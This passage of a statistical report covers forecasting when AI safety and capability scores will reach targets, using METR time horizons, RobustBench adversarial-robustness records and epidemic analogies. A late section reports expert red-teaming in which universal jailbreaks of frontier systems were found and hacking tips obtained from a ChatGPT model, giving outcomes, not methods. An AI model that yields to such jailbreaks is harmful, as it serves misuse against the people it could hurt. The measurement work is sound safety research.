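Thomas Kwa of METR replied to the post that METR had data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted all four shapes to the longer series, and their scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. But adding the older models put a visible kink in the data that no single smooth trend fit well.

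The replies were more critical of a separate claim, that METR's figures for 80% success were about ten times too high. Moss had assumed that METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Picking a task at random gives a lower figure, because unusually hard tasks reduce the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Staff answered that METR's curves already include the hard tasks, and Moss conceded having described METR's method incorrectly.

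For the newest model in the data, METR's 80% figure was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 for a random one. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built another Bayesian model, whose 80% figures for recent leading models were about double METR's. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times are only estimates. People had been timed on only about five of the thirty longest tasks. Moss calculated that choosing between typical and random tasks moves the forecast dates by only about a year, which is less than the choice of curve shape can move them.

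None of these replies showed that the data favour one trajectory. In a follow-up comment, Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, allowed for error in the human times and tried a line with one bend. The line fitted best with the bend in early 2024, and its slope was more than seven times steeper after that. When Korenblit combined the models to get the best predictions, the bent line received 64% of the weight. But it fitted only slightly better than the straight line, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

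The newest models matter most for the shape of the trend, and they are also the hardest to measure. METR (2026) said its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and are wider for recent models that complete most of the tasks. When METR corrected a modelling mistake, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier ones changed less. Such a correction changes the trend's shape without any new data. Bounded safety scores are also hard to measure precisely near their ceiling, and there are usually fewer data points to compensate.

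### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they try to predict an outbreak's peak from its early growth. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) extended a standard epidemic model to let healthy people enter and leave lockdown, then fitted it to daily records from Spain's first wave of COVID-19, up to 29 March 2020.

The curve matched the past well, but the 95% range of forecasts included both a flattening epidemic and continued exponential growth. The fit gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring infections to a peak. Infections did peak, around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, after the fitted data ended, so the peak doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

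In this model, growth slows after any lockdown. Infections then fall if the lockdown is strict enough, and otherwise settle into slower exponential growth. The slowdown can look the same in both cases, so it is poor evidence that a peak is coming. Logistic and Gompertz curves cannot represent the second case, because they always level off. Shrinking gains in a safety score are similarly ambiguous. The score may be approaching a ceiling, or the developer may have moved staff to other work and progress may be continuing at a slower pace.

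Castro and colleagues also generated error-free data from their own equations, using settings under which the lockdown fails. The fit still produced a wide range of forecasts, including a 3% chance that the lockdown would work. The fitting method allowed for some noise even though the data had none, which probably explains part of the range. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the forecasts.

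They trace part of the difficulty to identifiability. More detailed models look more realistic, but many combinations of their parameters can reproduce the same data. Measuring some parameters separately helps, although the remaining free ones are often still enough to fit the data.

### How much of the curve is enough?

The uncertainty does shrink as the data cover more of an S-curve. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured this with some 35,000 fits to simulated data. They varied the noise and the share of the curve that the data covered, and published tables of the resulting errors. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. (Modis later quoted the same rule with 95% confidence.)

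The errors in the parameters are also linked. In the simulations, a fit with a 10% lower growth rate could have a ceiling up to twice as high. Modis's forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, which Modis counted as within the expected error.

A 20% error in the ceiling is far too large for a bounded metric, though it may be tolerable for sales. If the true ceiling is 95%, the estimate could be anywhere from 76% to 114%. A safety series can easily meet both conditions, since many start above 50% and a 200-item test measures a score of 80% to within about 3 points. The fitted ceiling can't be far below the current score, because the curve has to pass close to the readings, but it could still be above 100%.

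A more recent result concerns the number of observations. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how many are needed to distinguish steady progress from accelerating progress. In their model, improvements arrive at random times. Under steady progress the average wait stays the same, while under acceleration each improvement makes the next one come sooner. They gave the observer every advantage: the observer sees each improvement, knows the initial pace, and knows exactly how strong any acceleration would be. These are the smallest numbers of observations that keep the chance of error at or below 5%:

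| Increase in pace per improvement | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 130 |
| 4% | 30 |
| 31% | 9 |
| 145% | 5 |

Even when the pace more than doubles with every improvement, the observer needs five observations to tell the curves apart. Because the effect accumulates, information grows roughly with the cube of the number of observations, so twice as many observations provide about eight times as much information. If the initial pace is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the number of observations needed to rise by about 60%, although they have not proved this.

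The calculation is sound for the problem it describes, but growth in that problem has no ceiling, so the numbers do not transfer directly to a safety score. Li and colleagues list growth towards a ceiling as an open question. The calculation still shows that a short series can be inadequate even under unusually favourable conditions. A forecaster working with test scores also faces noisy measurements, an unknown starting pace and more than two candidate curves.

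### What would add information

Larger tests make it easier to compare individual models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's intervals are so wide that its test can't separate models that obviously differ in ability. But more items can't remove the scatter between models. If that scatter has a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, as in an earlier example, the better-fitting curve in the opening example would be the wrong one about 47% of the time, even with unlimited items.

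A longer series helps more. Another two years of readings every six months would bring the total to nine, and the score would have reached nearly 90%. If chance were the only source of error, about 2,800 items per test would then be enough for a 5% error rate, down from 18,000. But with model scatter of 0.3 logits, the choice between curves would still be wrong about 41% of the time even with unlimited items, so a longer series isn't enough on its own.

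Retesting older models on the current test, as Anthropic did for Petri 2.0, can lengthen a series without waiting for new models. This helps only if the older models follow the same trend. In METR's data, the early models introduced a change in slope, and a smooth curve fitted through all the points would have averaged two different rates of progress. It is best to plot the older scores before including them and to check whether the forecast changes without them.

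Developers can also fit several related series together. If five tests have different starting points and speeds but the same type of curve, each test adds evidence about that type. In the opening example, five independent series of five readings would need about 3,600 items per test instead of 18,000. However, the series are rarely independent, because the same models usually take all five tests. A model with unusually good safety training would score above the trend on every test, so the five series would repeat much of the same information. This is less of a problem when the tests include models from different developers, provided the developers' progress follows the same type of curve.

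Knowing the mechanism behind a curve can make up for missing data. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* shows this with the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016. The estimate of the epidemic's final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers drop to a low level from May, so the turning point had to come before then. When the researchers fixed it at the start of February, March or April, the estimate stabilized as they added data, and it was closest to the full-data estimate when the assumed date was near the real one.

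An audit can likewise fix the ceiling for a safety score. This removes one parameter from a free-ceiling logistic, which lowers its AICc penalty from 48 to 18 with six readings. The forecast still depends on whether the audit is right.

A developer's repair records could help a forecaster choose the type of curve, because the share of remaining failures removed each year is constant under shortfall decay but rises under the logit-linear curve. If the records listed which failures the team found, how much work each repair took and how many old failures returned, they would show whether repairs are speeding up and whether this comes from a larger team, better tools or easier problems. The forecaster could then base the choice of curve on a cause that is likely to continue after the last reading.

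## How far does the choice of curve move the date?

The record accuracies for image classifiers under attack on CIFAR-10 form one of the longest comparable series in AI safety. Eight curves fit the seven records from 2019 to 2024 about equally well, but one reaches 99% in 2031, another reaches it in 2062, and a third never reaches it.

### The CIFAR-10 record

The score in this series is robust accuracy, which counts a picture only if the classifier gets it right however an attacker changes it within the limit of 8 steps per pixel. Nobody can check every permitted change, so testers run several attacks and count the pictures the classifier gets right under all of them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that this gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A stronger attack can lower a model's score but not raise it.

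Croce and colleagues' public leaderboard, also named RobustBench, tests every entry with the same four attacks. If somebody finds another attack that lowers a model's score further, the leaderboard ranks the model by the lower score. The table shows each record according to the leaderboard's current scores, with the title of the paper behind it and the month that paper first appeared online.

| Date | Record | Paper |
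|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 44.04% | *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* |
| January 2019 | 54.92% | *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* |
| May 2019 | 59.53% | *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* |
| April 2020 | 60.04% | *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* |
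| March 2021 | 66.56% | *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* |
| February 2023 | 70.69% | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* |
| August 2023 | 71.07% | *Robust Principles* |
| April 2024 | 73.71% | *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* |

Nobody could have drawn up this table at the time. The standard attacks date from 2020, and they lowered the published scores of almost all the models that Croce and colleagues retested. Corrections have continued since then. For example, RobustBench lists a 2021 model that scored 71.28% on the standard attacks, but a further attack cut its score to 64.20%. Without that attack, the series would show a large jump in 2021 and then no new record until April 2024.

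Sampling error is a smaller problem here. The test has 10,000 pictures, so each score has a standard error of about half a point, and luck can't have inflated the record by much.

### Eight curves, one series

The fits below use the seven records from May 2019 onwards, all set by models that trained on extra images from outside the CIFAR-10 training set. Each curve is a straight line on its own scale, such as the logit scale for the logit-linear curve. Every record has equal weight, which is reasonable because all the tests are the same size and the scores are far from the ceiling.

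| Curve | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Straight line | 2026 | 2030 | 2031 | 2033 |
| Complementary log-log | 2026 | 2031 | 2034 | 2040 |
| Probit | 2026 | 2032 | 2037 | 2045 |
| Logit-linear | 2027 | 2033 | 2039 | 2052 |
| Gompertz | 2027 | 2034 | 2041 | 2056 |
| Shortfall decay | 2027 | 2035 | 2043 | 2062 |
| Logistic, ceiling 90% | 2027 | never | never | never |

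The root-mean-square error is between 1.3 and 1.4 points for all eight curves. They all miss the April 2020 record by more than two points and pass within half a point of the first and last records. The fit therefore gives almost no reason to prefer 2031 to 2062.

The five records between the first and last hardly affect the dates. Drawn through only the first and last records, a straight line reaches 90% in about 2030 and 99% in 2033, a logit-linear curve reaches them in 2033 and 2051, and a shortfall-decay curve reaches them in 2035 and 2061. Rounding the last record from 73.71% to 74% makes the shortfall-decay date for 99% about a year earlier.

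The choice of starting point matters more. Adding the records from 2017 and January 2019 moves the logit-linear date for 99% from 2052 to 2045 and the shortfall-decay date from 2062 to 2055, because robust accuracy rose faster in those years. Either starting point is defensible, so a forecaster should choose one before seeing the resulting dates.

The curve with a 90% ceiling is a serious candidate because there is evidence for a plateau near that level. Its fit is only negligibly better than the logit-linear curve's. The ceiling may be a little lower on RobustBench's scale, because Bartoldson and colleagues predicted their plateau using an attack that needs less compute and tends to give scores about one point higher than the leaderboard's.

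None of these curves accounts for the computing power that progress requires. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ calculations to train their record-setting model, so their estimate of 10³⁰ for human-level accuracy (about 90%) implies a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. If developers doubled the computing power behind each record attempt every six months, they would reach 10³⁰ in 2039, later than any date in the table for 90%. Doubling it once a year would take until 2054. Better methods could shorten the wait, and Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record with 20% less training computation. But extending a curve through time assumes that computing power and methods together will keep improving at the pace of 2019–2024.

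### What happened after April 2024

In April 2026, two years after Bartoldson and colleagues set the record, their 73.71% was still the top score on RobustBench. Other researchers had since reported higher scores. One modified version of the record-setting model scored 75.28% against the standard attacks, but a further attack reduced that to 73.10%.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan made a more ambitious claim in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (August 2024). They reported about 72% for a new type of defence, and about 78% when they also trained the model on attacked pictures. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained a model with the released code, and it scored 62% on the standard attacks and 11% on stronger ones. They could not test the 78% version because it was not public. Retests can be wrong too. Zhang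 and colleagues had to correct their first report because a bug let their attack make changes ten times larger than the rules allow.

The latest claim comes from *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026), which reports that replacing the final stage of Bartoldson and colleagues' model raised its score from 74.1% to 76.4% on a quarter of the test pictures. The new stage classifies each picture partly by comparing it with the others in the same batch. Wang warns that standard attacks would overstate the robustness of such a model, and so designed a separate test. The score is not directly comparable with the official record, and further testing has often lowered earlier claims of this kind.

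The curves had predicted more than either figure:

| Curve | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 80.6% | 81.2% |
| Straight line | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Complementary log-log | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Probit | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| Logit-linear | 78.3% | 78.7% |
| Gompertz | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| Shortfall decay | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Logistic, ceiling 90% | 77.5% | 77.8% |
| Reported score | 73.7% (official) | 76.4% (Wang) |

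The official record was at least 3.8 points below all eight curves, about three times the typical error in the original fits. Even Wang's score would be 1.4 points below the lowest curve. The slower curves came closer than the faster ones.

In April 2026, the standing record was 4.6 points below the logit-linear curve after 24 months without a change. This is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks. Every reading in the series comes from the month a new record was set, and the record then stays flat until the next one, so it can fall behind a rising curve in between. In January 2023, it was 3.8 points below the same curve after 22 months without a change, and a new record closed the gap a month later.

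The forecast depends heavily on how these later scores are treated. The table shows how adding a single reading to the original seven changes the logit-linear dates.

| Reading added | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2033 | 2052 |
| 78%, August 2024 | 2031 | 2048 |
| 76.4%, June 2026 | 2034 | 2055 |
| Unchanged record, April 2026 | 2036 | 2059 |

If RobustBench accepted Wang's score, the new record would move the forecast date later, because it is below the curve. The 78% claim would have moved the date for 99% almost four years earlier, based on a score that nobody outside the team could check. Forecasters should therefore wait for an independent retest before adding a record, or at least show the dates with and without it.

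### How much the target matters

For a target of 80%, all eight curves give dates within 21 months of one another. For 90%, the seven curves that reach the target give dates spread across almost seven years, and for 99% the spread is 31 years.

The choice of curve also affects how far the date moves when the target changes. Raising the target from 99% to 99.5% halves the number of failures allowed and delays the date by two months on the straight line, about five years on the logit-linear curve, and eight years under shortfall decay.

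The forecast date is most sensitive when the target is just below the curve's ceiling. The logistic curve with a 90% ceiling reaches 85% in 2032, 88% in 2038 and 89% in 2042. Rounding a target of 88.5% to 89% could move the date by more than two years, and rounding it to 90% would leave no date, because the curve never reaches 90%.

The target is often the easiest part of the forecast to change. If a developer accepts 95% instead of 99%, the logit-linear date is about 13 years earlier, a bigger change than any plausible improvement in the fitting method could make. Whoever sets the target should see the dates for several nearby values before choosing one. The choice should still depend on the consequences of the remaining failures, not on which date is most convenient.

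### A range for a single curve

So far, each curve has given a single date. Even if the logit-linear curve is the right one, its growth rate is uncertain. With *t* in years since May 2019, the fitted line is

logit = *a* + *bt*, where *a* = 0.393 and *b* = 0.1287

and the crossing date, *t*\*, is the time at which the line reaches the target's logit:

*t*\* = (logit(target) − *a*)/*b*

For 99%, this is (4.595 − 0.393)/0.1287, or 32.7 years after May 2019, which is the start of 2052.

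The delta method, which converted errors in scores into errors in logits, can also convert the errors in *a* and *b* into an error in the date:

standard error of *t*\* ≈ (*s*/*b*) × √(1/*n* + (*t*\* − *m*)²/*S*)

Here *n* is the number of readings and *m* is their average date. *S* is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from that average, and *s* is the typical scatter of the logits around the line. For the seven records, *s* is 0.0676, *m* is 2.44 years and *S* is 20.8. The standard error for the 99% date is therefore

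(0.0676/0.1287) × √(1/7 + 30.2²/20.8) ≈ 3.5 years

Nearly all of this comes from the second term under the square root, which reflects uncertainty about the growth rate. The further the target is from the data, the more an error in the growth rate matters.

With seven readings and two fitted parameters, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side. This is more than the usual 1.96 because the scatter is estimated from only five independent pieces of information. The interval is 9.0 years either way, from 2043 to the end of 2060.

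The delta method always gives a symmetric interval, but the uncertainty in the date is lopsided. The 95% interval for the growth rate runs from 0.091 to 0.167 logits a year. The higher rate would make the crossing date about seven years earlier, and the lower rate would make it nearly thirteen years later.

Fieller's method, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, allows for this. For any date *t*, the fitted line has a margin of error, which widens with distance from the data. The method keeps every date at which the target is within that margin:

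|*a* + *bt* − logit(target)| ≤ *q* × *s* × √(1/*n* + (*t* − *m*)²/*S*)

where *q* is the same multiplier, 2.57. On a chart, the interval starts where the upper edge of the margin reaches the target and ends where the lower edge does. For 99%, it runs from 2045 to 2064.

### Why there may be no latest date

Fieller's interval can also have no upper end. Far from the data, the lower edge of the margin rises at a rate of about *b* minus *q* times the standard error of *b*. If that rate is negative, the lower edge eventually falls, and it may never reach the target. The data are then consistent with no progress, so they can't give a latest date.

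This would have happened to anyone who fitted a logit-linear curve to this series in March 2021. The four records since May 2019 give a growth rate of 0.181 logits a year with a standard error of 0.065. With only two independent pieces of information about the scatter, the multiplier is 4.30, and 4.30 × 0.065 is 0.28, which is more than the growth rate. Fieller's interval for the 99% date starts in early 2029 and never ends. (Strictly, it also includes dates before 1979, which correspond to curves that fall over time.)

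The delta method gives a finite interval for the same four records, from 2008 to 2077. The interval starts eleven years before the first reading, when the score was certainly not 99%. The data do not support a safe latest date, but a reader who saw only the upper end might take 2077 for one.

Before publishing a range, a forecaster can divide the growth rate by its standard error and compare the ratio with the multiplier. For the seven records the ratio is 8.7, well above the multiplier of 2.57, so both methods work and their intervals differ by only a few years. When the ratio is below the multiplier, the data support an earliest date but no latest one.

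### What a bootstrap adds

A bootstrap estimates the range by simulation. The forecaster draws seven times at random, with replacement, from the seven gaps between the scores and the fitted line, then adds the draws to the line to make an artificial series. Fitting a curve to each of thousands of such series gives a set of crossing dates, and the middle 95% of them form the interval.

For this series, the bootstrap gives about 2047 to 2059 for 99%, a much narrower range than Fieller's interval. The bootstrap underestimates the uncertainty for two reasons. A fitted line passes closer to its own data than the true line does, so the misses are too small. The simulation also assumes that those seven misses cover the full range of possible errors, whereas Fieller's method uses a larger multiplier to account for the scatter being poorly known.

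Another version of the bootstrap draws whole records at random instead of misses. Each record is then missing from about a third of the artificial series. This includes the first and last records, which do most to determine the growth rate, so some series would cover a much shorter period than the real one. A bootstrap is useful for complicated curves that have no simple formula, but with seven readings it shouldn't replace Fieller's method for a straight line on the logit scale.

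### Within one curve and between curves

The table compares the 95% ranges for the logit-linear curve with the spread of dates from the seven curves that reach every target.

| Target | Logit-linear date | Delta method | Fieller | Seven curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2033 | 2029–2036 | 2030–2038 | 2028–2035 |
| 95% | 2039 | 2034–2044 | 2035–2046 | 2030–2043 |
| 99% | 2052 | 2043–2060 | 2045–2064 | 2031–2062 |

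For a 90% target, the choice of curve matters about as much as the uncertainty within one curve. For a 99% target, the spread between curves is 31 years, while Fieller's interval for a single curve is about 20 years wide. Excluding exponential growth and the straight line, which both continue past 100%, reduces the spread between curves to about 22 years, similar to the width of Fieller's interval.

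The spread of dates across curves also adds to the uncertainty shown by each curve's interval. Fieller's interval for the 99% date runs from 2053 to 2077 under shortfall decay, and its upper end is 13 years later than that of the logit-linear interval. Neither the intervals nor the spread of dates includes the possibility that the score never reaches the target, which may be the most likely outcome for this series at 95% and 99%. A classifier that got every valid picture right and all 727 invalid ones wrong would score 92.7%, which is below both targets.

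### Combining the curves

Someone planning a budget may need a single forecast instead of eight. One way to get it is to give each curve a weight, meaning the probability that it describes the future best, and to keep a separate weight for never reaching the target. Suppose a forecaster chooses these weights for the 90% target:

| Possibility | Weight | Date for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10% | 2030 |
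| Logit-linear | 25% | 2033 |
| Shortfall decay | 25% | 2035 |
| Ceiling at or below 90% | 40% | never |

The forecaster then picks a date and works out, for each curve, the chance of having crossed the target by then. Treating the curve's margin of error as a probability distribution gives this number. At the start of 2035, for example, the chance is 99% for the straight line, 83% for the logit-linear curve and 33% for shortfall decay. Multiplying each by its weight and adding them up gives

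0.10 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.83 + 0.25 × 0.33 ≈ 39%

The same calculation gives a 5% chance by the start of 2030 and a 59% chance by the start of 2040. The chance hardly rises after that because it can't exceed 60%. The median, the date when the chance reaches 50%, is in 2036.

Averaging the curves' predicted scores instead would be a mistake. With a 40% weight on a ceiling of 90%, the average would level off at 96% even if all the other curves went to 100%. It would pass 90% on a definite date, which hides the 40% chance that the score never reaches 90%. It would also never reach 99%, although 60% of the weight is on curves that do.

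The mean date is no better, because it is infinite if there is any chance of never reaching the target. Replacing "never" with a distant year makes the mean depend on the year chosen. In the example, changing that year from 2100 to 2200 would move the mean 40 years later but leave the median in 2036. If the weight on never reaching the target is above 50%, there is no median date either, but the forecaster can still report the chance of reaching the target by particular years.

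### Where the weights come from

A forecaster can use backtests to weight the curves, fitting each one to early data and giving more weight to those that come closer to later scores. Against the official record in April 2026, the straight line missed by 5.8 points, the logit-linear curve by 4.6 and shortfall decay by 3.9. Weighting them in inverse proportion to their squared misses would give them 21%, 34% and 45% of the probability left after setting aside the chance that the target is never reached.

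A single later score is a very small backtest, and a new record next month could reverse the ranking of the curves. Backtests on many similar series would be more informative, provided they include scores close to their ceilings, because a curve that predicts well between 60% and 75% can still predict poorly between 90% and 99%.

Backtests are also little help in estimating the chance that the target is never reached. Like the ceiling itself, that chance has to be estimated mainly from an audit of the test or from knowledge of the methods. It should be higher for higher targets. For CIFAR-10, a 40% chance may be reasonable for a target of 90%, but the invalid pictures justify a much higher chance for a target of 99%.

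Alternatively, forecasters can state prior weights for the curves, based on which mechanism of progress they find most plausible, and adjust those weights as backtests accumulate.

These weights are subjective, so two forecasters with the same data could choose different weights and publish different dates. The calculation could also make a guess look like a measurement. In the example, lowering the weight on never reaching the target from 40% to 20% moves the median date earlier, to late 2034. Raising it to 60% leaves no median date, because the forecast then gives the target less than a 50% chance of ever being reached.

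Choosing a single curve is also a choice of weights, since it gives that curve 100% and the others zero. A forecaster who publishes only the logit-linear date has assumed that there is no chance of a 90% ceiling, which is a much stronger claim than giving the ceiling a weight of 20% or 60%. Any particular set of weights may still be inaccurate, so the forecaster should publish the date from each curve next to the weights. Readers who disagree with the weights can then recalculate the combined date. If reasonable changes to the weights move the median by decades or leave no median date, the individual dates are more useful than the combined one.

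## Does switching to an unbounded scale solve the problem?

In the CIFAR-10 example, the curves differed mostly over the last few points below 100%. One proposal is to replace the percentage with a measure that has no ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete or the hours an expert needs to break its safeguards. If that quantity doubles at a steady rate, the forecaster can extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale without estimating *K*.

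Switching to an unbounded scale cannot by itself change the date when a forecast reaches its target. A straight line through logits becomes an S-curve when converted to percentages, and both reach 99% on the same day. The date changes only if the forecaster extends a different curve because of the new scale, or if the new scale adds measurements that the old test could not provide.

### Time horizons

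METR builds its measure from ordinary pass-or-fail results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the steps. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. (Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.) An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

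*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β).

GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and the agent usually works several times faster.

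A safety version of the time horizon might measure the longest task that a model completes without misconduct. A model that misbehaves half the time is of little use, so the horizon would need a high reliability threshold, which brings back the difficulty of measuring rates near 100%. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

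### Ability scores that link several tests

The second version gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, as in the work by Ho and colleagues described earlier. Its main advantage is that a new test can replace an old one when scores on the old one approach the maximum.

Suppose model A scores 73% on an old safety test. Model B scores 95% on the old test and 27% on a harder new one. Model C takes only the new test and scores 50%. If the old test's difficulty is 0 and one unit of ability adds one logit on both tests, model A's ability is 1.0 and model B's is 2.9. Model B's score on the new test puts it 1.0 below that test's difficulty, which is therefore 3.9. Model C's ability is also 3.9, because it scores 50% on that test. Model C would score about 98% on the old test, leaving few failures to count, but it fails half of the new one.

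The link depends entirely on model B. If each test has 200 items, sampling error in its two scores gives the link a standard error of 0.36 logits, or about eight months of progress at the earlier example's rate of 0.55 logits a year. That error carries over to every model scored only on the new test. Scoring more models on both tests would reduce it. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with three or fewer test results for this reason, but their table of models and benchmarks was still only about a fifth full.

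The units are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit size using WinoGrande, an older language test, and GPT-5 scores 2.65 on their scale. It scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of the same method that uses a different scale.

To give the numbers a meaning, Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion from ability, *C*, to METR's horizon in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

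For GPT-5 this gives a horizon of about three hours, reasonably close to METR's figure. But because the conversion is exponential, an error of 0.1 units of ability changes the horizon by about 45%. Extending the ability trend for three years, to October 2028, gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images. The same could happen with safety, since a model may resist attackers well but still mislead users. A single ability score for both would depend on how many tests of each kind it included.

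### Effort needed to cause a failure

The third version counts the attempts needed to make a model fail. If every attempt has the same independent chance, *q*, of causing a failure, the first failure takes 1/*q* attempts on average. That is 100 attempts for a model that resists 99% of them and 1,000 for one that resists 99.9%. This measure is one divided by the shortfall, so it grows exponentially if the shortfall decays exponentially.

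Switching to an unbounded scale can improve how safety is measured as well as how scores are reported. A fixed test of 200 attempts will usually record no failures for a model that resists 99.9% of them. If testers instead continue until they record ten failures, they will know the failure rate to within about a third, however low it is. For this model, they would need about 10,000 attempts.

The best-known result of this kind comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts searched each system for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests. Finding one took 10 minutes of expert time on the first system and over 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

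Two points provide very little evidence about a trend, because any two-parameter curve fits them exactly. If the time grew 40-fold every six months, the next two systems would take 280 hours and 11,200 hours (more than five years of full-time work). A straight line through the same two points gives 14 and 21 hours.

The factor of 40 is uncertain. If finding an attack were pure luck, with the same chance of success in every minute, the 95% range for the true ratio would run from about 1 to 1,600, because the waiting time for one success varies so much. Experts search more systematically, so the real range is probably narrower, but one success per system is too little data to estimate how much narrower.

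A publicly known weakness was enough to break the first system, while the second required a new attack. Both tests covered only biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended areas. The Institute found large differences between developers and between types of request, and warned against reading its report as a forecast. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* nevertheless presents the result as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

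A later result shows the risk of extending the 40-fold trend. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the Institute's team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This was a different category of misuse, so it isn't a third data point in the same trend. But applying that trend to safeguards in general would have predicted hundreds of hours.

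An index of general capability cannot substitute for a safety scale either. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a science test, with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097). It concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

### The same results on different scales

Three models released in 2025 show how much the conversion matters. On METR's tasks, o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%.

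| Scale | o3 | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Change, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 66% | 70% | 75% | up 9 points |
| Failures | 34% | 30% | 25% | down 26% |
| Odds of success | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 | up 55% |
| Time horizon (o3 = 1) | 1 | about 1.5 | about 3 | roughly tripled |

The horizon triples because the task lengths span about 16 doublings, from one second to more than 20 hours. If the tasks were spread evenly, each doubling would contain about 6% of them. A model that gained 6 points would then double its horizon, and one that gained 9 would nearly triple it. A steady rise in the score therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

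METR had to test whether success falls smoothly as human time rises. It does on METR's software tasks, but on some other kinds of task, such as understanding videos, human time predicts success poorly and the method doesn't work well.

Even on METR's tasks, equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their model predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard one. They also see no reason to assume that tasks longer than today's will follow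 the same pattern, so a straight line on the chart could bend even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

### What happens when the test runs out

The horizon has no upper limit, but the tasks used to estimate it have a maximum length, as METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions shows. The suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and none was longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. It passed more than 80% of the tasks, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

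A simplified case shows why such a model is hard to measure. Suppose that the longest tasks with good data take people two hours. The horizon then depends on the success rate at two hours and on the slope, β:

| Success on two-hour tasks | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours | 20 hours |
| 95% | 38 hours | 270 hours |

For the weakest model, the slope makes no difference because the 50% point lies within the data. For the strongest, the forecaster must extend the curve far beyond the last task, and a modest change in slope multiplies the estimate by seven. The near-ceiling problem therefore remains, but it now affects the curve used to produce each reading instead of the trend over time.

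METR's modelling mistake involved regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. Its software had been penalising steep slopes, which made the fitted curves slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve could stay high for longer and then drop more steeply.

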